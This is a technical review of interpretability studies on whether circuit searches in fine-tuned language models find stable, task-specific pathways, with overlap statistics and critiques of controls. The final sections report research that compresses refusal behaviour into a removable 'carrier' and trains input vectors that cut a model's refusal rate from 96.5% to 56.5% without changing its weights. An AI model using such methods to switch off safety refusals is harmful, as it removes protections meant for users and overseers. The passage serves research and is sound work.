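Pathways can have little overlap even when the model does the task in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested for this by running each pathway on prompts from the other samples. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three samples of a condition. Yet in all five models, a pathway's average accuracy on another sample from the same condition was between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on its own sample.

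The edges that ACDC selected in at least three of the five conditions formed a shared core that recovered at least 99% of the pathways' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions recovered far less, with 67% in Pythia-160M and 14% in Pythia-1.4B.

The difference between the two cores makes sense if many connections are interchangeable. When the task can use either of two connections, ACDC may keep one in some searches and the other in the rest. The strict core then omits both because neither appears in every search, even though the task needs one of them.

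Connections that appeared in only one condition seem to have no special function there. When the researchers added them to the strict core, accuracy rose almost as much in the other conditions as in the one where ACDC had found them. In Pythia-1.4B, it rose by 0.756 in the original condition and 0.733 in the others. With mean ablation, the gains were 0.141 and 0.093, so only about two thirds of the benefit carried over. The paper reports that the difference was not statistically significant in any model, but the mean-ablation result is more compatible with some specialisation than the main result is.

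The tests can detect separate mechanisms where they exist. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablation had already shown that the two rules used different groups of components. The procedure found different pathways for the two rules in these models, with poor transfer between them.

This is a strong reason to test pathways on each other's prompts before calling them different mechanisms. But Pythia learned to copy in pre-training, and a model may not have as many interchangeable routes for something it learned in a short fine-tuning run. Because models fine-tuned with different seeds have different weights, a researcher would also have to remove the heads found under one seed from the model trained with another and see whether the behaviour disappears.

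The comparisons from arithmetic and reasoning training used EAP-IG, which did much worse than ACDC on the four larger Pythia models when the pathways were the same size. EAP-IG's pathways recovered only 2% to 15% of the models' accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. This evaluation kept only the selected edges. A common, looser practice keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected edge. On the strict core in Pythia-1.4B, the looser practice raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. Two studies can therefore report similarly faithful pathways even if only one has found the connections that matter.

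### Random searches and different search methods

The search can give different results even with the same model and prompts, as it did with Nam and colleagues' gates for attention heads.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, also fit gates, but to whole attention and MLP blocks, heads and neurons at the same time. Each gate mixes a component's output on the normal prompt with its output on a corrupted prompt:

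output = m × clean output + (1 − m) × corrupted output

The search uses a random number to compute each component's gate, m, so another seed could lead to a different set of components. A penalty pushes the gates towards zero, and at the end of the search each component is either included in the pathway or left out. If an MLP block is left out, so are all of its neurons.

Haider and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 show that the choice of method can matter as much as the seed. On the task with two named people, an existing edge-pruning method kept all 12 MLPs and reached an accuracy of 95.2%. Their node-pruning method kept only six and reached 95.8%, though it followed the full model's probabilities less closely. The number of MLPs differs partly because edge pruning keeps an MLP as long as one of its connections remains.

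### Keeping only what survives many searches

A possible remedy is to repeat the search many times and keep the components that nearly always appear. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a mathematical guarantee. The method randomly deletes examples from the dataset, runs any search algorithm on the rest, and repeats. A component is included in the pathway if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, excluded if it is absent from more than that share, and left undecided otherwise.

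The guarantee covers small changes to the dataset. Let p be the probability of deleting any one example, and suppose someone alters r examples. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all r of them, and the search gives the same result as before. The alteration can therefore lower a component's share of appearances by at most 1 − pʳ. The component keeps its majority if

τ − (1 − pʳ) > 0.5

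With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, this holds for up to five altered examples, since 0.9⁵ is 0.59 and the share stays above 0.54. The drawback is that each search then uses only about a tenth of the data. With p = 0.5 and the same τ, the guarantee wouldn't hold for even one altered example.

Anani and colleagues did much of their testing on image classifiers, where the certified pathways were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on unusual images. They also tested GPT-2 Small, without fine-tuning it, on three language tasks, using EAP-IG to find the pathways. On these tasks, the certified pathways were at least as accurate as the ordinary ones, with up to 80% fewer edges.

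Certification deals only with the sample of prompts, and a stable component isn't necessarily important. The method may also do badly when components can replace each other. If component A appears in half the runs and component B in the other half, the method will leave both undecided, even if the task always needs one or the other. The weak performance of the strict core in Pythia-1.4B suggests that this could be a problem in larger models.

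### The initial values of a LoRA adapter

LoRA adds a product BA to a weight matrix, where A usually starts as random numbers and B as zeros. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) froze A and looked for the entries of B most worth training. They scored each entry by the size of its average gradient before training and selected the 10,000 highest-scoring entries, out of about 20 million adapter parameters.

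The selection hardly depended on which examples were sampled. In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, selections made from separate samples of a set of school mathematics problems overlapped by 95%, compared with less than 0.1% expected by chance. Ten examples were enough to recover over 90% of the entries found with 100.

Using a new random A changed which entries scored highest, but the top entries stayed in the same layers and the same kinds of matrix. They were mostly in the attention value and output matrices and the MLP down-projections.

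The algebra of LoRA explains this pattern. On a single example with input x, the gradient for the entry in row i and column j of B is

gradient = dᵢ × (Ax)ⱼ

where dᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's ith output. Since B starts at zero, the adapter has no effect yet, so dᵢ doesn't depend on A. Suppose that d is 2 for the first output and 0.1 for the second, and that Ax is (3, 0.5). The largest gradient is 2 × 3 = 6, in row 1 and column 1. If another random A gives (0.5, 3), the largest gradient is still 6 and still in row 1, but now it is in column 2. The columns are arbitrary in any case, because swapping two columns of B and the matching rows of A leaves the product BA unchanged. Some of the apparent instability is therefore only a change of labels.

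These scores describe the model before training. They show that the places where training would first have the most effect are stable, but training could still end with different components producing the behaviour.

### Where repeated reinforcement learning changes the weights

Mukherjee and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with full fine-tuning using two different seeds. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60.5% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% if the changes were independent. The Jaccard similarity was 0.43, compared with 0.22 expected by chance.

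Balashov compares two runs on different training data, though the figures don't count as separate evidence from those of Mukherjee and colleagues. One run changed about 37% of the weights and the other about 15%. The weights changed in both runs made up 26.7% of the larger set and 67.1% of the smaller one, each about 1.8 times what chance would predict. Balashov sees this as a sign that reinforcement learning tends to update a consistent core of weights.

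The chance level is probably too low because it assumes that every weight is equally likely to register a change. Rounding makes some weights more likely to register a change than others, and many of these will be the same in both runs because both start from the same base model. A fairer baseline would compare weights of similar size within the same matrix.

Even a real core of this kind might not be necessary for learning. Adewuyi and colleagues nearly always matched full training with 20 random 1% masks, although the masks' average Jaccard similarity was only 0.005, as expected by chance. Reinforcement learning may repeatedly update similar sets of weights when all weights are free to change, but the tasks in these experiments could be learned without any particular set.

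### Heads that recur because the model always needs them

The same heads can also matter repeatedly without being specific to a task. In *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, Lin (2024) trained GPT-2 on a decision task from neuroscience. Each prompt uses numbers to describe moving coloured dots and names one property, motion or colour. The model must compare the numbers for that property and choose left or right.

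Lin disabled each head in turn and found that disabling a few of them, mostly in the later layers, caused large drops in accuracy. The same heads were important in models fine-tuned with different hyperparameters (settings such as the number of training examples). But their attention patterns didn't look specific to the task, and Lin suspects that GPT-2 developed them in pre-training for general use. If so, they would probably appear after fine-tuning on almost anything. Lin compared the models by eye, without measuring their overlap, and varying the hyperparameters doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

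Lin also trained a GPT-2 from scratch on the same task, and only heads in its first layer were critical. The starting weights can therefore determine which heads a trained model uses, although a model with no pre-training is an extreme comparison.

### The missing test with other base models

The pre-training seed is the least tested of the five sources of variation for fine-tuned language models, because none of these studies varies it. The fine-tuning seed is the second least tested. Prasanna and colleagues varied it for heads and MLPs in BERT, and Mukherjee and colleagues varied it for individual weights in a decoder, but neither group tested whether the same heads or MLPs carry a new behaviour when a decoder is fine-tuned again with a different seed. The 17 heads behind the bad medical advice, for example, come from a single training run.

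Models with different pre-training seeds are also harder to compare. Two fine-tuned copies of the same base model start with identical heads, so "head 7 in layer 12" refers to corresponding heads in both. In two separately pre-trained models, the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the Jaccard similarity between lists of heads would be close to chance even if the mechanisms were the same. Researchers would have to match heads by what they do, or compare only the layer and the type of component.

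Testing the claim about middle-layer MLPs requires comparing only layers and component types. One could pre-train several small models that differ only in their seed, fine-tune each one several times on the same task, and measure how much task performance drops when the MLPs or the attention heads in each third of the layers are removed. If the middle-layer MLPs mattered most in some base models but not in others, their importance would depend on the pre-training seed.

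## Whether different tasks use different pathways

Repeated searches for a single task may find different pathways, so low overlap between two tasks' pathways is weak evidence that the tasks use different ones unless searches for the same task overlap more. Some overlap is also expected by chance, and only overlap above that level suggests that the tasks share a pathway.

Each task in a model could have its own module, or the tasks could share a core of components and each use some others as well. The difference matters for removing a behaviour, because deleting a separate module should leave other tasks unaffected, while deleting part of a shared core would damage several at once.

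### Eight tasks in one RoBERTa model

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned a single RoBERTa-base model on eight datasets at once, covering sentiment, paraphrase, inference and other classification tasks. It was about as accurate as separate models trained on one dataset each. They then ran the grafting search on this joint model once per dataset, which gave eight small sets of weights, called regions. They measured overlap as the share of one task's region that is also in another task's region.

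Most regions for different tasks overlapped very little. The overlap was slightly greater for similar tasks, such as judging film reviews and judging customer reviews, or inference on the SNLI and MNLI datasets.

Two regions can share far more weights than two random sets would, even if their tasks have nothing in common, because the search strongly favours the 36,864 LayerNorm weights. Two random sets of 5,000 weights out of 85 million would share 0.3 weights on average. If half of each region fell at random among the LayerNorm weights, two regions would share about 170 weights, though this is only 3.4% of a region.

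Search noise probably doesn't explain the differences between tasks, because Panigrahi and colleagues describe the overlap as large between regions found with different training sets for the same task. However, the amount of overlap depends on the settings, and it rose when all eight searches started from the same mask of most-moved weights instead of an empty one.

Testing each graft on the other tasks is more informative than counting shared weights. The tests measured what share of the joint model's improvement over the base model each graft recovered. Each graft mainly helped its own dataset and a few related ones. The graft for MRPC, a set of paraphrase pairs, helped with QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, but the QQP graft didn't help with MRPC. The graft for QNLI, the question-answering task, also helped with QQP, perhaps because both involve questions.

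The researchers also merged the regions of several tasks and grafted the union. In five such groups, the union kept around 70% of the gains on the group's own tasks and related ones, but barely improved other tasks. Adjusting the union with ten gradient steps raised this to about 80%. The search had found each region separately, so the fact that they mostly worked together is good evidence for separable modules. Fully independent modules would combine without any loss, though, so the missing 30% suggests some interference, unless the single grafts already fell short of the joint model by a similar amount.

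Joint training may itself have caused some of the separation. A model trained on eight tasks at once performs better if the tasks don't interfere with each other, and Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that this encourages localisation. That would explain why AdamW produced good sparse grafts in joint models but not in single-task ones. In eight separately fine-tuned models, the tasks might therefore depend on less distinct sets of weights.

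### Learning three tasks in sequence

A model trained on one task after another often loses the earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If tasks use different weights, confining each task to its own region should prevent it. Panigrahi and colleagues tried this with QNLI, then news topics (AG News), then the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2):

| Training | QNLI | AG News | SST-2 |
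|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 88.0% | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| One model, ordinary training in sequence | 67.5% | 87.6% | 92.0% |
| Each task confined to its own region | 86.5% | 90.8% | 92.5% |

They took each task's region from an earlier, separate run on that task. For each new task, they trained only the weights in its region that were not already in an earlier task's region. To test a task, they reset the model to its base values and restored only the weights trained for that task and the tasks before it.

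This procedure protects QNLI whether or not the tasks naturally use different weights, because later training can't change QNLI's region and the reset undoes all later changes. The 86.5% result therefore shows that a small region can be enough for QNLI, but not that training on the other tasks would have left that region unchanged without this protection.

The scores on the later tasks are better evidence about separation. If their regions had overlapped heavily with the earlier ones, few weights would have remained to train. But AG News and SST-2 scored almost the same as when each one's region was trained alone (91.2% and 92.2%), so these tasks hardly competed for weights, at least when each could use only a few thousand. The tasks are quite different, however, and two inference datasets would be a harder test. The method also has to be told which task each input belongs to, so it amounts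 to storing three small edits to a base model rather than producing one model that can do all three tasks at once.

### The layers that four LoRA adapters depend on

*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* lists the seven most important of the 24 layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B for each of four datasets. Only layers 0, 1 and 2 appear in all four lists, and the average Jaccard similarity between two lists was 39.5%. The paper concludes that the important layers depend strongly on the task.

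Two random choices of seven layers from 24 share 7 × 7/24 layers on average, or about 2.04. That corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of 2.04/(14 − 2.04), or about 0.17. The reported similarity is more than twice as high. To turn it back into a number of layers, let J be the similarity:

shared layers = 14 × J / (1 + J) = 14 × 0.395 / 1.395 ≈ 4

So two datasets share about four layers, three of which are the early layers common to all datasets. Each dataset's list has four other layers, chosen from the remaining 21, and two lists share about one of these. Random choice would give an average overlap of 4 × 4/21, or 0.76. If the average pair is typical, the three early layers account for nearly all the overlap above chance.

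In fact no pair is quite typical. The two instruction datasets have a similarity of 75.0%, which means six shared layers. Three other pairs have 27.3%, which means they share only layers 0 to 2. The average then leaves about four shared layers for each of the last two pairs. Apart from the two instruction datasets, which are Chinese and English versions of the same kind of data, the datasets share fewer later layers than chance would predict. (The layers that the paper names for code and dialogue include five in common, one more than its average allows. Counting five there doesn't change this conclusion.)

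The early overlap is very unlikely to be due to chance, since four random lists would share only 0.17 layers on average. But the shared layers may not be a core that fine-tuning built, since early layers have an advantage in this kind of test whatever the task.

The paper also reports repeat selections using different prompts from the same dataset, though on the base model without an adapter. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, these repeats had a similarity of 0.653, or about 5.5 shared layers out of seven. The comparison is closer in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the selections within and across datasets all came from the base model. Repeats on one dataset again had a similarity of 0.653, while selections from different datasets had similarities of 0.453 to 0.512. The dataset clearly affects which layers are selected, but much of the mismatch between datasets also appears between two samples from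 the same dataset.

Layers chosen for one dataset can still be useful for another. When the 3-billion-parameter model was trained on English instructions, accuracy was 75.2% if the adapted layers had been selected with English instructions, 73.5% if they had been selected with code data, and 70.2% if they had been chosen at random. The code-selected layers therefore kept about two thirds of the advantage over random ones, which would not be expected if the two tasks used entirely separate modules.

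*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* reports that, across several Qwen and Llama models, layer importance varied most between tasks in the middle layers, at 30% to 60% of the depth. If that is right, middle layers could be critical for one task and dispensable for another, and studies of single tasks would reach different conclusions about them.

### Attention heads for grammar and arithmetic

Comparing tasks by attention head is finer-grained than comparing them by layer. In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) looked for the heads behind three abilities in Gemma-9B: judging whether a noun agrees with the word before it ("that actress" or "that actresses"), checking sums, and checking short arithmetic stories. They describe no fine-tuning on these tasks, so their results concern abilities the model already had.

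Their score doesn't use the model's answers. They take the final layer's activations at the end of the text, reduce them to at most five dimensions, and measure how well a simple classifier separates correct examples from incorrect ones. The search first finds the quarter of the layers whose removal hurts this score most. It then prunes the heads in those layers, aiming for the smallest set in which any ten heads are enough to bring the score back above a threshold:

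threshold = score without those layers + 0.25 × (full score − score without those layers)

"Enough" here means recovering a quarter of the score lost without the layers. For checking sums, the full score was 0.99 and the score without the layers was 0.55, so the threshold was 0.66. This is a much weaker standard than the one for grafts in RoBERTa, which had to keep 95% of the accuracy.

Chowdhary and colleagues ran the search 20 times per task and compared the heads it selected most often. These heads hardly overlapped between any two tasks. Grammar relied mainly on layers 0 to 6, the arithmetic stories used layers 0 to 3 and 11 to 20, and checking sums used heads throughout the network. With a loose cut-off that included weaker heads, grammar and sums had a Jaccard similarity of about 20%. With a stricter cut-off, the similarity was about 9% for grammar and sums and about 10% for sums and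 stories.

The paper concludes that grammar and sums share weak heads while the two arithmetic tasks share strong ones. The conclusion about the arithmetic tasks rests on a difference between 9% and 10%. Either figure could be above or below chance, depending on the size of the sets of heads. Two random sets would score about 14% if each contained a quarter of the heads, and under 3% if each contained a twentieth.

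It is also unclear how stable the sets of heads are. Chowdhary and colleagues found different heads in different runs and suspect that each task has several equivalent sets. Using heads that recur across runs reduces this problem. But each run can only pick heads from a quarter of the layers, so a task may seem to use the whole network because different runs chose different layers. The result suggests that heads are specialised, but it doesn't show that removing one task's heads would preserve performance on another task.

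### Ten ways of editing a string

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) tested pathways on one another's tasks. Their model was a 58-million-parameter encoder-decoder, which reads the whole input before writing the output. They trained it from scratch on ten string operations, so there was no base model or fine-tuning. The advantage of these tasks is that the relationships between them are known exactly. For example, copying returns a string unchanged, while echoing returns it with the last symbol doubled.

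They fitted a mask over the individual neurons in the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, with a penalty on its size, and replaced every neuron outside the mask with its average. The table shows how accurately some of the resulting pathways did their own task, and how well they could stand in for the pathway for copying, which was itself 99% accurate:

| Operation | Its own pathway on this operation | Its own pathway on copying | The copying pathway on this operation |
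|---|---|---|---|
| Echo (double the last symbol) | 93% | 83% | 0% |
| Repeat (write the string twice) | 86% | 90% | 0% |
| Swap (exchange first and last symbols) | 94% | 65% | 16% |
| Shift (move the first symbol to the end) | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Reverse | 96% | 0% | 10% |

In the echo and repeat results, the pathways seem to share a core set of components, with some tasks needing extra ones. If copying needs components A and B, and echoing needs A, B and C, then the echo pathway can also copy, but the copying pathway lacks C and can't echo. The one-sided transfer between the two paraphrase datasets in RoBERTa could have the same cause, although nobody tested that explanation there.

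Reversing a string looks more like a separate module, since its pathway can't copy at all. Even when two tasks sound similar, the pathway for one may partly work for the other but not vice versa. Two of the operations join a pair of strings, one in the given order and one in the opposite order. The pathway for the opposite order was 64% accurate at joining strings in the given order, but the pathway for the given order was 0% accurate at joining them in the opposite order.

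The choice of score also affects how similar two tasks seem. Mondorf and colleagues measured faithfulness by how closely a pathway's output probabilities matched the full model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The copying pathway scored 0.74 on echoing, although it never produced a correct answer. The two tasks' outputs are identical except at the end, and where they differ, the pathway's faithfulness was only 0.47.

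### Combining two pathways for two-step arithmetic

If pathways are modular, merging the pathways for two simple tasks should give a pathway for a task that needs both. Mondorf and colleagues report that unions and similar combinations of the pathways they found can account for behaviour that the original pathways don't cover.

Wang and colleagues tried the same idea in fine-tuning, using two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. They merged the pathway for addition and subtraction with the pathway for multiplication and division, and used the union to approximate the pathway for the two-step task. They conclude that the approximation works and that using the union to guide fine-tuning improves performance on these problems.

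This supports reuse, but the match could be good for other reasons. All these pathways come from one model, and all the tasks involve reading numbers and writing a number, so the pathways would probably share many components anyway. A union is also up to twice as large as either pathway, which makes it more likely to contain any given connection. The evidence would be stronger if this union fit the two-step task better than an equally large union of two unrelated pathways, such as those for number sequences and least common multiples. Even if the union contains the right connections, it may leave out something the task needs, because the model has to pass the result of the subtraction to the multiplication, which neither simple task requires.

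### How the unit of counting changes the verdict

Two tasks can seem to use identical or completely separate pathways, depending on whether a researcher counts layers, heads or weights. Suppose a model has ten layers, each with ten heads of 100 weights. In each of the first five layers, task A uses heads 1 and 2, and task B uses heads 2 and 3. Task A uses half of the weights in head 2 and task B uses the other half, while each task uses all the weights in its other head. The two tasks therefore use the same layers, share half of their heads, and have no weights in common.

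| Unit | Shared by A and B | Used by at least one | Jaccard similarity | Random sets of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Heads | 5 | 15 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Weights | 0 | 1,500 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Two tasks can appear to share a pathway when overlap is counted in layers, but to use separate modules when it is counted in weights. In the published results, overlap rises with the size of the unit. Weight regions in RoBERTa barely overlap, the frequently selected heads in Gemma-9B overlap by about a tenth, and the top layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B overlap by about two fifths. Earlier comparisons of whole pathways also found much higher overlap in components than in the connections between them. These studies used different models, tasks and search methods, so the choice of unit can't explain all of the difference, but larger units do raise the measured overlap.

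The right unit for comparing pathways depends on the purpose. Someone deciding where to put a LoRA adapter needs to know which layers a task uses, while someone planning to disable heads needs to know which heads it uses. If A and B were real behaviours, removing all of A's heads would damage B, even though resetting A's weights to their base values might not affect B.

A graft contains only weights that fine-tuning changed, whereas head and layer searches count everything a task depends on, whether or not fine-tuning changed it. The graft runs on top of a complete base model, so the grafted regions exclude whatever that model already provides for all eight tasks, such as recognising words and grammar. The RoBERTa result is therefore evidence that the changes for different tasks can be separate, but it does not show how much of the underlying computation the tasks share.

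The evidence fits a shared core with task-specific additions better than it fits fully separate modules. Layers selected with the wrong dataset still perform better than randomly chosen ones, and the pathways for echoing and repeating a string can also copy it. Much of the core probably existed before fine-tuning. The additions for different tasks can overlap very little, at least in a small model trained on all its tasks together.

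## Whether training or removing only the pathway works

If a pathway carries a fine-tuned task, training only that pathway should teach the model the task, and removing it should remove the model's ability to do it. Training or removing a random subnetwork of the same size should have less effect.

Training or removing only the pathway, then checking the whole model's answers, is a more demanding test than the search itself. Every search returns some set of components, and that set will usually look good on the prompts and metric used in the search. Comparing the pathway with a random set of components matters just as much. If training a random set works equally well, the model can learn the task in many places and the pathway is only one of them. If removing a random set also destroys the behaviour, the removal was probably too large to reveal anything about the pathway.

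### Training the components behind correct reasoning

*Constructive Circuit Amplification* trains only the components that favour correct steps in mathematical reasoning. Its method has three stages.

The researchers begin by finding the pivotal token, the first one in a solution that changes whether the final answer is correct. They collect a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. One comes from always choosing the most probable next token, and the other from random sampling. They then give the model longer and longer openings of the sampled solution and let it finish each one. In one problem about absent pupils, the model had written "6 girls were absent, but". Continuing with "no" led to a wrong answer, while "the" led to the right one.

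Next, they look for components that favour the right token at that point. A mask value m between 0 and 1 multiplies each component's output by 1 + m, so a fully selected component has twice its normal output. The search minimises

loss = −(score of the right token − score of the wrong token) + λ × (sum of the mask values)

where λ sets how strongly the search prefers a small mask. The mask covers MLP neurons and the query, key and value parts of attention heads.

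Finally, they train only the selected components for 50 gradient steps to raise the right token's score relative to the wrong one's, and keep the version that does best on validation problems.

They tested the method on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems generated from 100 templates. The table shows accuracy on new problems from the same templates:

| Model | Before training | Selected components only | All components | LoRA |
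|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% |

The paper's headline result is a gain of up to 11.4 points from changing as little as 1.59% of the components. Both figures come from Gemma-2-2B, and 1.59% is actually the largest share changed in any of the experiments. In Gemma-2-9B, changing 0.17% produced a gain of 7.4 points.

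These percentages make the selected set look smaller than it is, because a whole head counts the same as a single neuron. In Gemma-2-2B, the mask selected about 180 of the model's 208 query heads. Together with the selected key and value heads and about 4,000 neurons, they contain roughly a tenth of the model's weights outside the embeddings.

Restricting training to the selected components did not consistently improve accuracy. The researchers tested four models with two methods of finding the pivotal token, the original one and a simpler one that takes the first token where the two solutions differ. Training every component did better in five of the eight comparisons. The choice of method mattered more, and when only the selected components were trained, accuracy was 1.8 to 8.5 points higher with the more careful method.

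A better argument for the mask is that it can protect other abilities, though the evidence for this comes from the simpler way of finding tokens. With that method, training all of Gemma-2-9B lowered its score on trivia questions by 4.0 points, while training only the selected components lowered it by 0.4. With the careful method, no general test fell by more than 0.6 points, with or without the mask.

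The experiment shows that the selected components are enough to learn the improvement. It has no control with a random mask of the same size, so it doesn't show that these components are better than others.

### Choosing which layers to adapt

Circuit-aware LoRA uses a pathway to set the rank of each layer's adapter. Wang and colleagues found which edges changed when they fine-tuned their arithmetic models, then gave higher-rank adapters to the layers with the most changes. This improved performance by 2.46% on average over standard LoRA with a similar number of trained weights.

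Some other uneven division of the weights might work just as well as one based on the changed edges, so beating standard LoRA doesn't establish that those edges were the right guide. The changed edges were concentrated in the middle layers, where some clustering would occur by chance. A useful control would therefore give the middle layers the same extra capacity without using information about any pathway.

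Adaptive-LoRA, the method proposed in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, needs no earlier round of fine-tuning. It scores the layers of the base model by zero ablation and trains adapters only in those with the highest scores. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it selected eight of 28 layers. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of commonsense reasoning:

| LoRA rank | All 28 layers | Eight selected layers |
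|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.5% | 49.8% |
| 8 | 53.1% | 55.1% |
| 16 | 56.9% | 59.1% |
| 32 | 60.4% | 62.2% |

Training only the selected layers gave better results at every rank with 3.5 times fewer trained weights, but each figure comes from a single seed. Accuracy rose by about 12 points between rank 4 and rank 32 with both methods, so the smaller adapters may have been undertrained, and a different learning rate might change the comparison.

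The advantage also shrank in larger models. With the same seed, it was 0.0 points for Qwen3-8B and −0.2 for Qwen3-32B, although averages over three runs were slightly positive. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gain was 1.9 points, but nearly all of it came from one of the eight tests, where accuracy rose from 60.6% to 73.8%.

When the researchers adapted 12 of 36 layers to Chinese instructions, the selected layers gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 25% lower than random layers did, which supports the selection. The difference was 4.10, implying perplexities of about 12.3 for the selected layers and 16.4 for the random ones. Adapting all 36 layers gave 5.75, so by this measure training only the selected layers worked less well than training all of them.

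Layer scores therefore help when someone can adapt only a few layers. But the scores come from the base model's ordinary predictions, so using them does not test a pathway that fine-tuning created. The selected layers also include attention and MLPs, and the adapters were on the attention matrices.

### When random weights are good enough

In the clearest comparison with random sets, Sehanobish and Lovering trained either only the entries of LoRA's matrix B that had scored highest before training or the same number of entries chosen at random.

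| Model and training | Before | Random entries | Chosen entries | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised, general instructions | 53.0% | 61.6% | 61.9% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, supervised, general instructions | 68.7% | 69.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO, school mathematics | 9.5% | 9.8% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO, harder mathematics | 53.6% | 55.2% | 74.8% | 74.6% |
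| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO, harder mathematics | 43.6% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 50.8% |

In supervised fine-tuning, training random entries worked nearly as well as training chosen ones, much like the random heads in LoFiT. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, training random entries hardly improved the Qwen base models, while training the chosen entries matched full LoRA. The results for instruction-tuned Llama models were mixed. In the last row, training random entries produced most of the gain, but it made the same model slightly worse at school mathematics than before training.

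Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the difference to how consistent the gradients are. In supervised fine-tuning, gradients from different steps pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.85, while in GRPO the similarity was close to zero. An entry that moves by 1 unit per step for 400 steps ends 400 units away if every step has the same sign, but typically only about 20 units away if the signs are random, because the steps mostly cancel. When most entries have random signs, learning depends on finding the few that move in a consistent direction.

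Sehanobish and Lovering report that training random adapter entries left performance at the base model's level. This seems to conflict with Adewuyi and colleagues, who matched full reinforcement learning by training a random 1% of a model's weights. The number of weights trained may explain the difference. For the smaller Qwen models, Sehanobish and Lovering often trained only 10,000 of about 20 million adapter entries, whereas 1% of a model with 1.5 billion weights is 15 million. However, their result held at every budget they tried, so size may not be the whole explanation.

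The chosen entries don't match the claim about middle-layer MLPs. In the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, 70% to 98% of the chosen entries were in layers 0 to 4. The value matrices held 21% to 39% of the chosen entries but only about 1% of all entries in B. The MLP gate and up-projection matrices held only 16% to 44% of the chosen entries, although they held about 76% of all entries.

However, Sehanobish and Lovering compared the predictions read from each layer before and after training and found the largest differences in later layers.

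They also checked whether the scores identify entries that matter in an ordinary LoRA adapter. They trained all the entries, then set some to zero. Accuracy fell faster when they started with the entries that ranked highest on a related gradient score than when they chose entries at random, in both models and on both mathematics datasets. In the 7-billion-parameter model, where the adapter had added 21.6 points on the harder problems, the largest loss was 12.2 points. This is better evidence of location than the training comparison, because training had not forced the adapter to rely on those entries.

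### Confining a behaviour to chosen weights

A removal test is easier to pass if training has put the behaviour in a known place. *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ordinary supervised fine-tune and then compresses the behaviour into a "carrier". As in grafting, the model is θ₀ + m⊙Δ, but here the algorithm adjusts both the mask m and the weight changes Δ.

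The mask has a gate for each row and each column of a weight matrix. A weight can differ from its base value only if both of its gates are open. The algorithm closes as many gates as it can while keeping the task loss within a set limit:

minimise the number of open gates, subject to task loss ≤ ε

As gates close, the remaining weights can change to take over what the closed ones did.

Lin and colleagues tried this with three behaviours in four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters:

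| Behaviour | Sparsity of the mask | Ordinary fine-tune | Carrier only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "I don't know" to everything | 38–78% | 100% of answers | 97.5–100% of answers |
| Refusing harmful requests | 59–84% | 94–100% refused | 88.5–98% refused |
| Writing like Shakespeare | 30–55% | 0.79–1.75 out of 5 | 0.26–1.18 out of 5 |

The two easily specified behaviours survived almost intact, but the style lost much of its strength even with a less sparse mask. Lin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning spreads a style more widely through the model. The size of a carrier also depends on how much loss the researcher allows. In Qwen3-0.6B, raising the limit from 0.05% to 10% above the reference loss increased the sparsity for refusals from 72% to 91%, but moved the model's outputs further from those of the ordinary fine-tune.

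Lin and colleagues describe the carrier as necessary by construction, because all the weights outside it have their base values and resetting it gives back the base model exactly. The same would be true of an ordinary fine-tune if one called all its changed weights the carrier. The achievement is that this carrier is smaller, but the guarantee doesn't show that every part of it is needed.

A control experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that much of the sparsity comes from the extra training. They took a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that refused harmful requests, kept its weight changes fixed, and searched only for a mask. Two versions of this search reached 28% and 34% sparsity, compared with 81% when the weights could also change.

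The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the fixed-weight versions refused slightly more requests and stayed closer to the original fine-tune. The test also covers only one model and one task, and masks made from whole rows and columns could miss useful weights that are scattered. Still, the test is direct evidence that ordinary fine-tuning had not already concentrated the behaviour in a set of weights as small as the one that further training produced.

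### Switching a carrier off

Resetting a carrier's weights undoes the behaviour automatically, so Lin and colleagues tried the harder task of undoing it without changing any weights. They trained 20 artificial input vectors, placed before the prompt, to make the carrier's outputs resemble the base model's. With these vectors, the DeepSeek model's refusal rate fell from 96.5% to 56.5%, close to the base model's 47.5%. "I don't know" answers practically disappeared in all four models.

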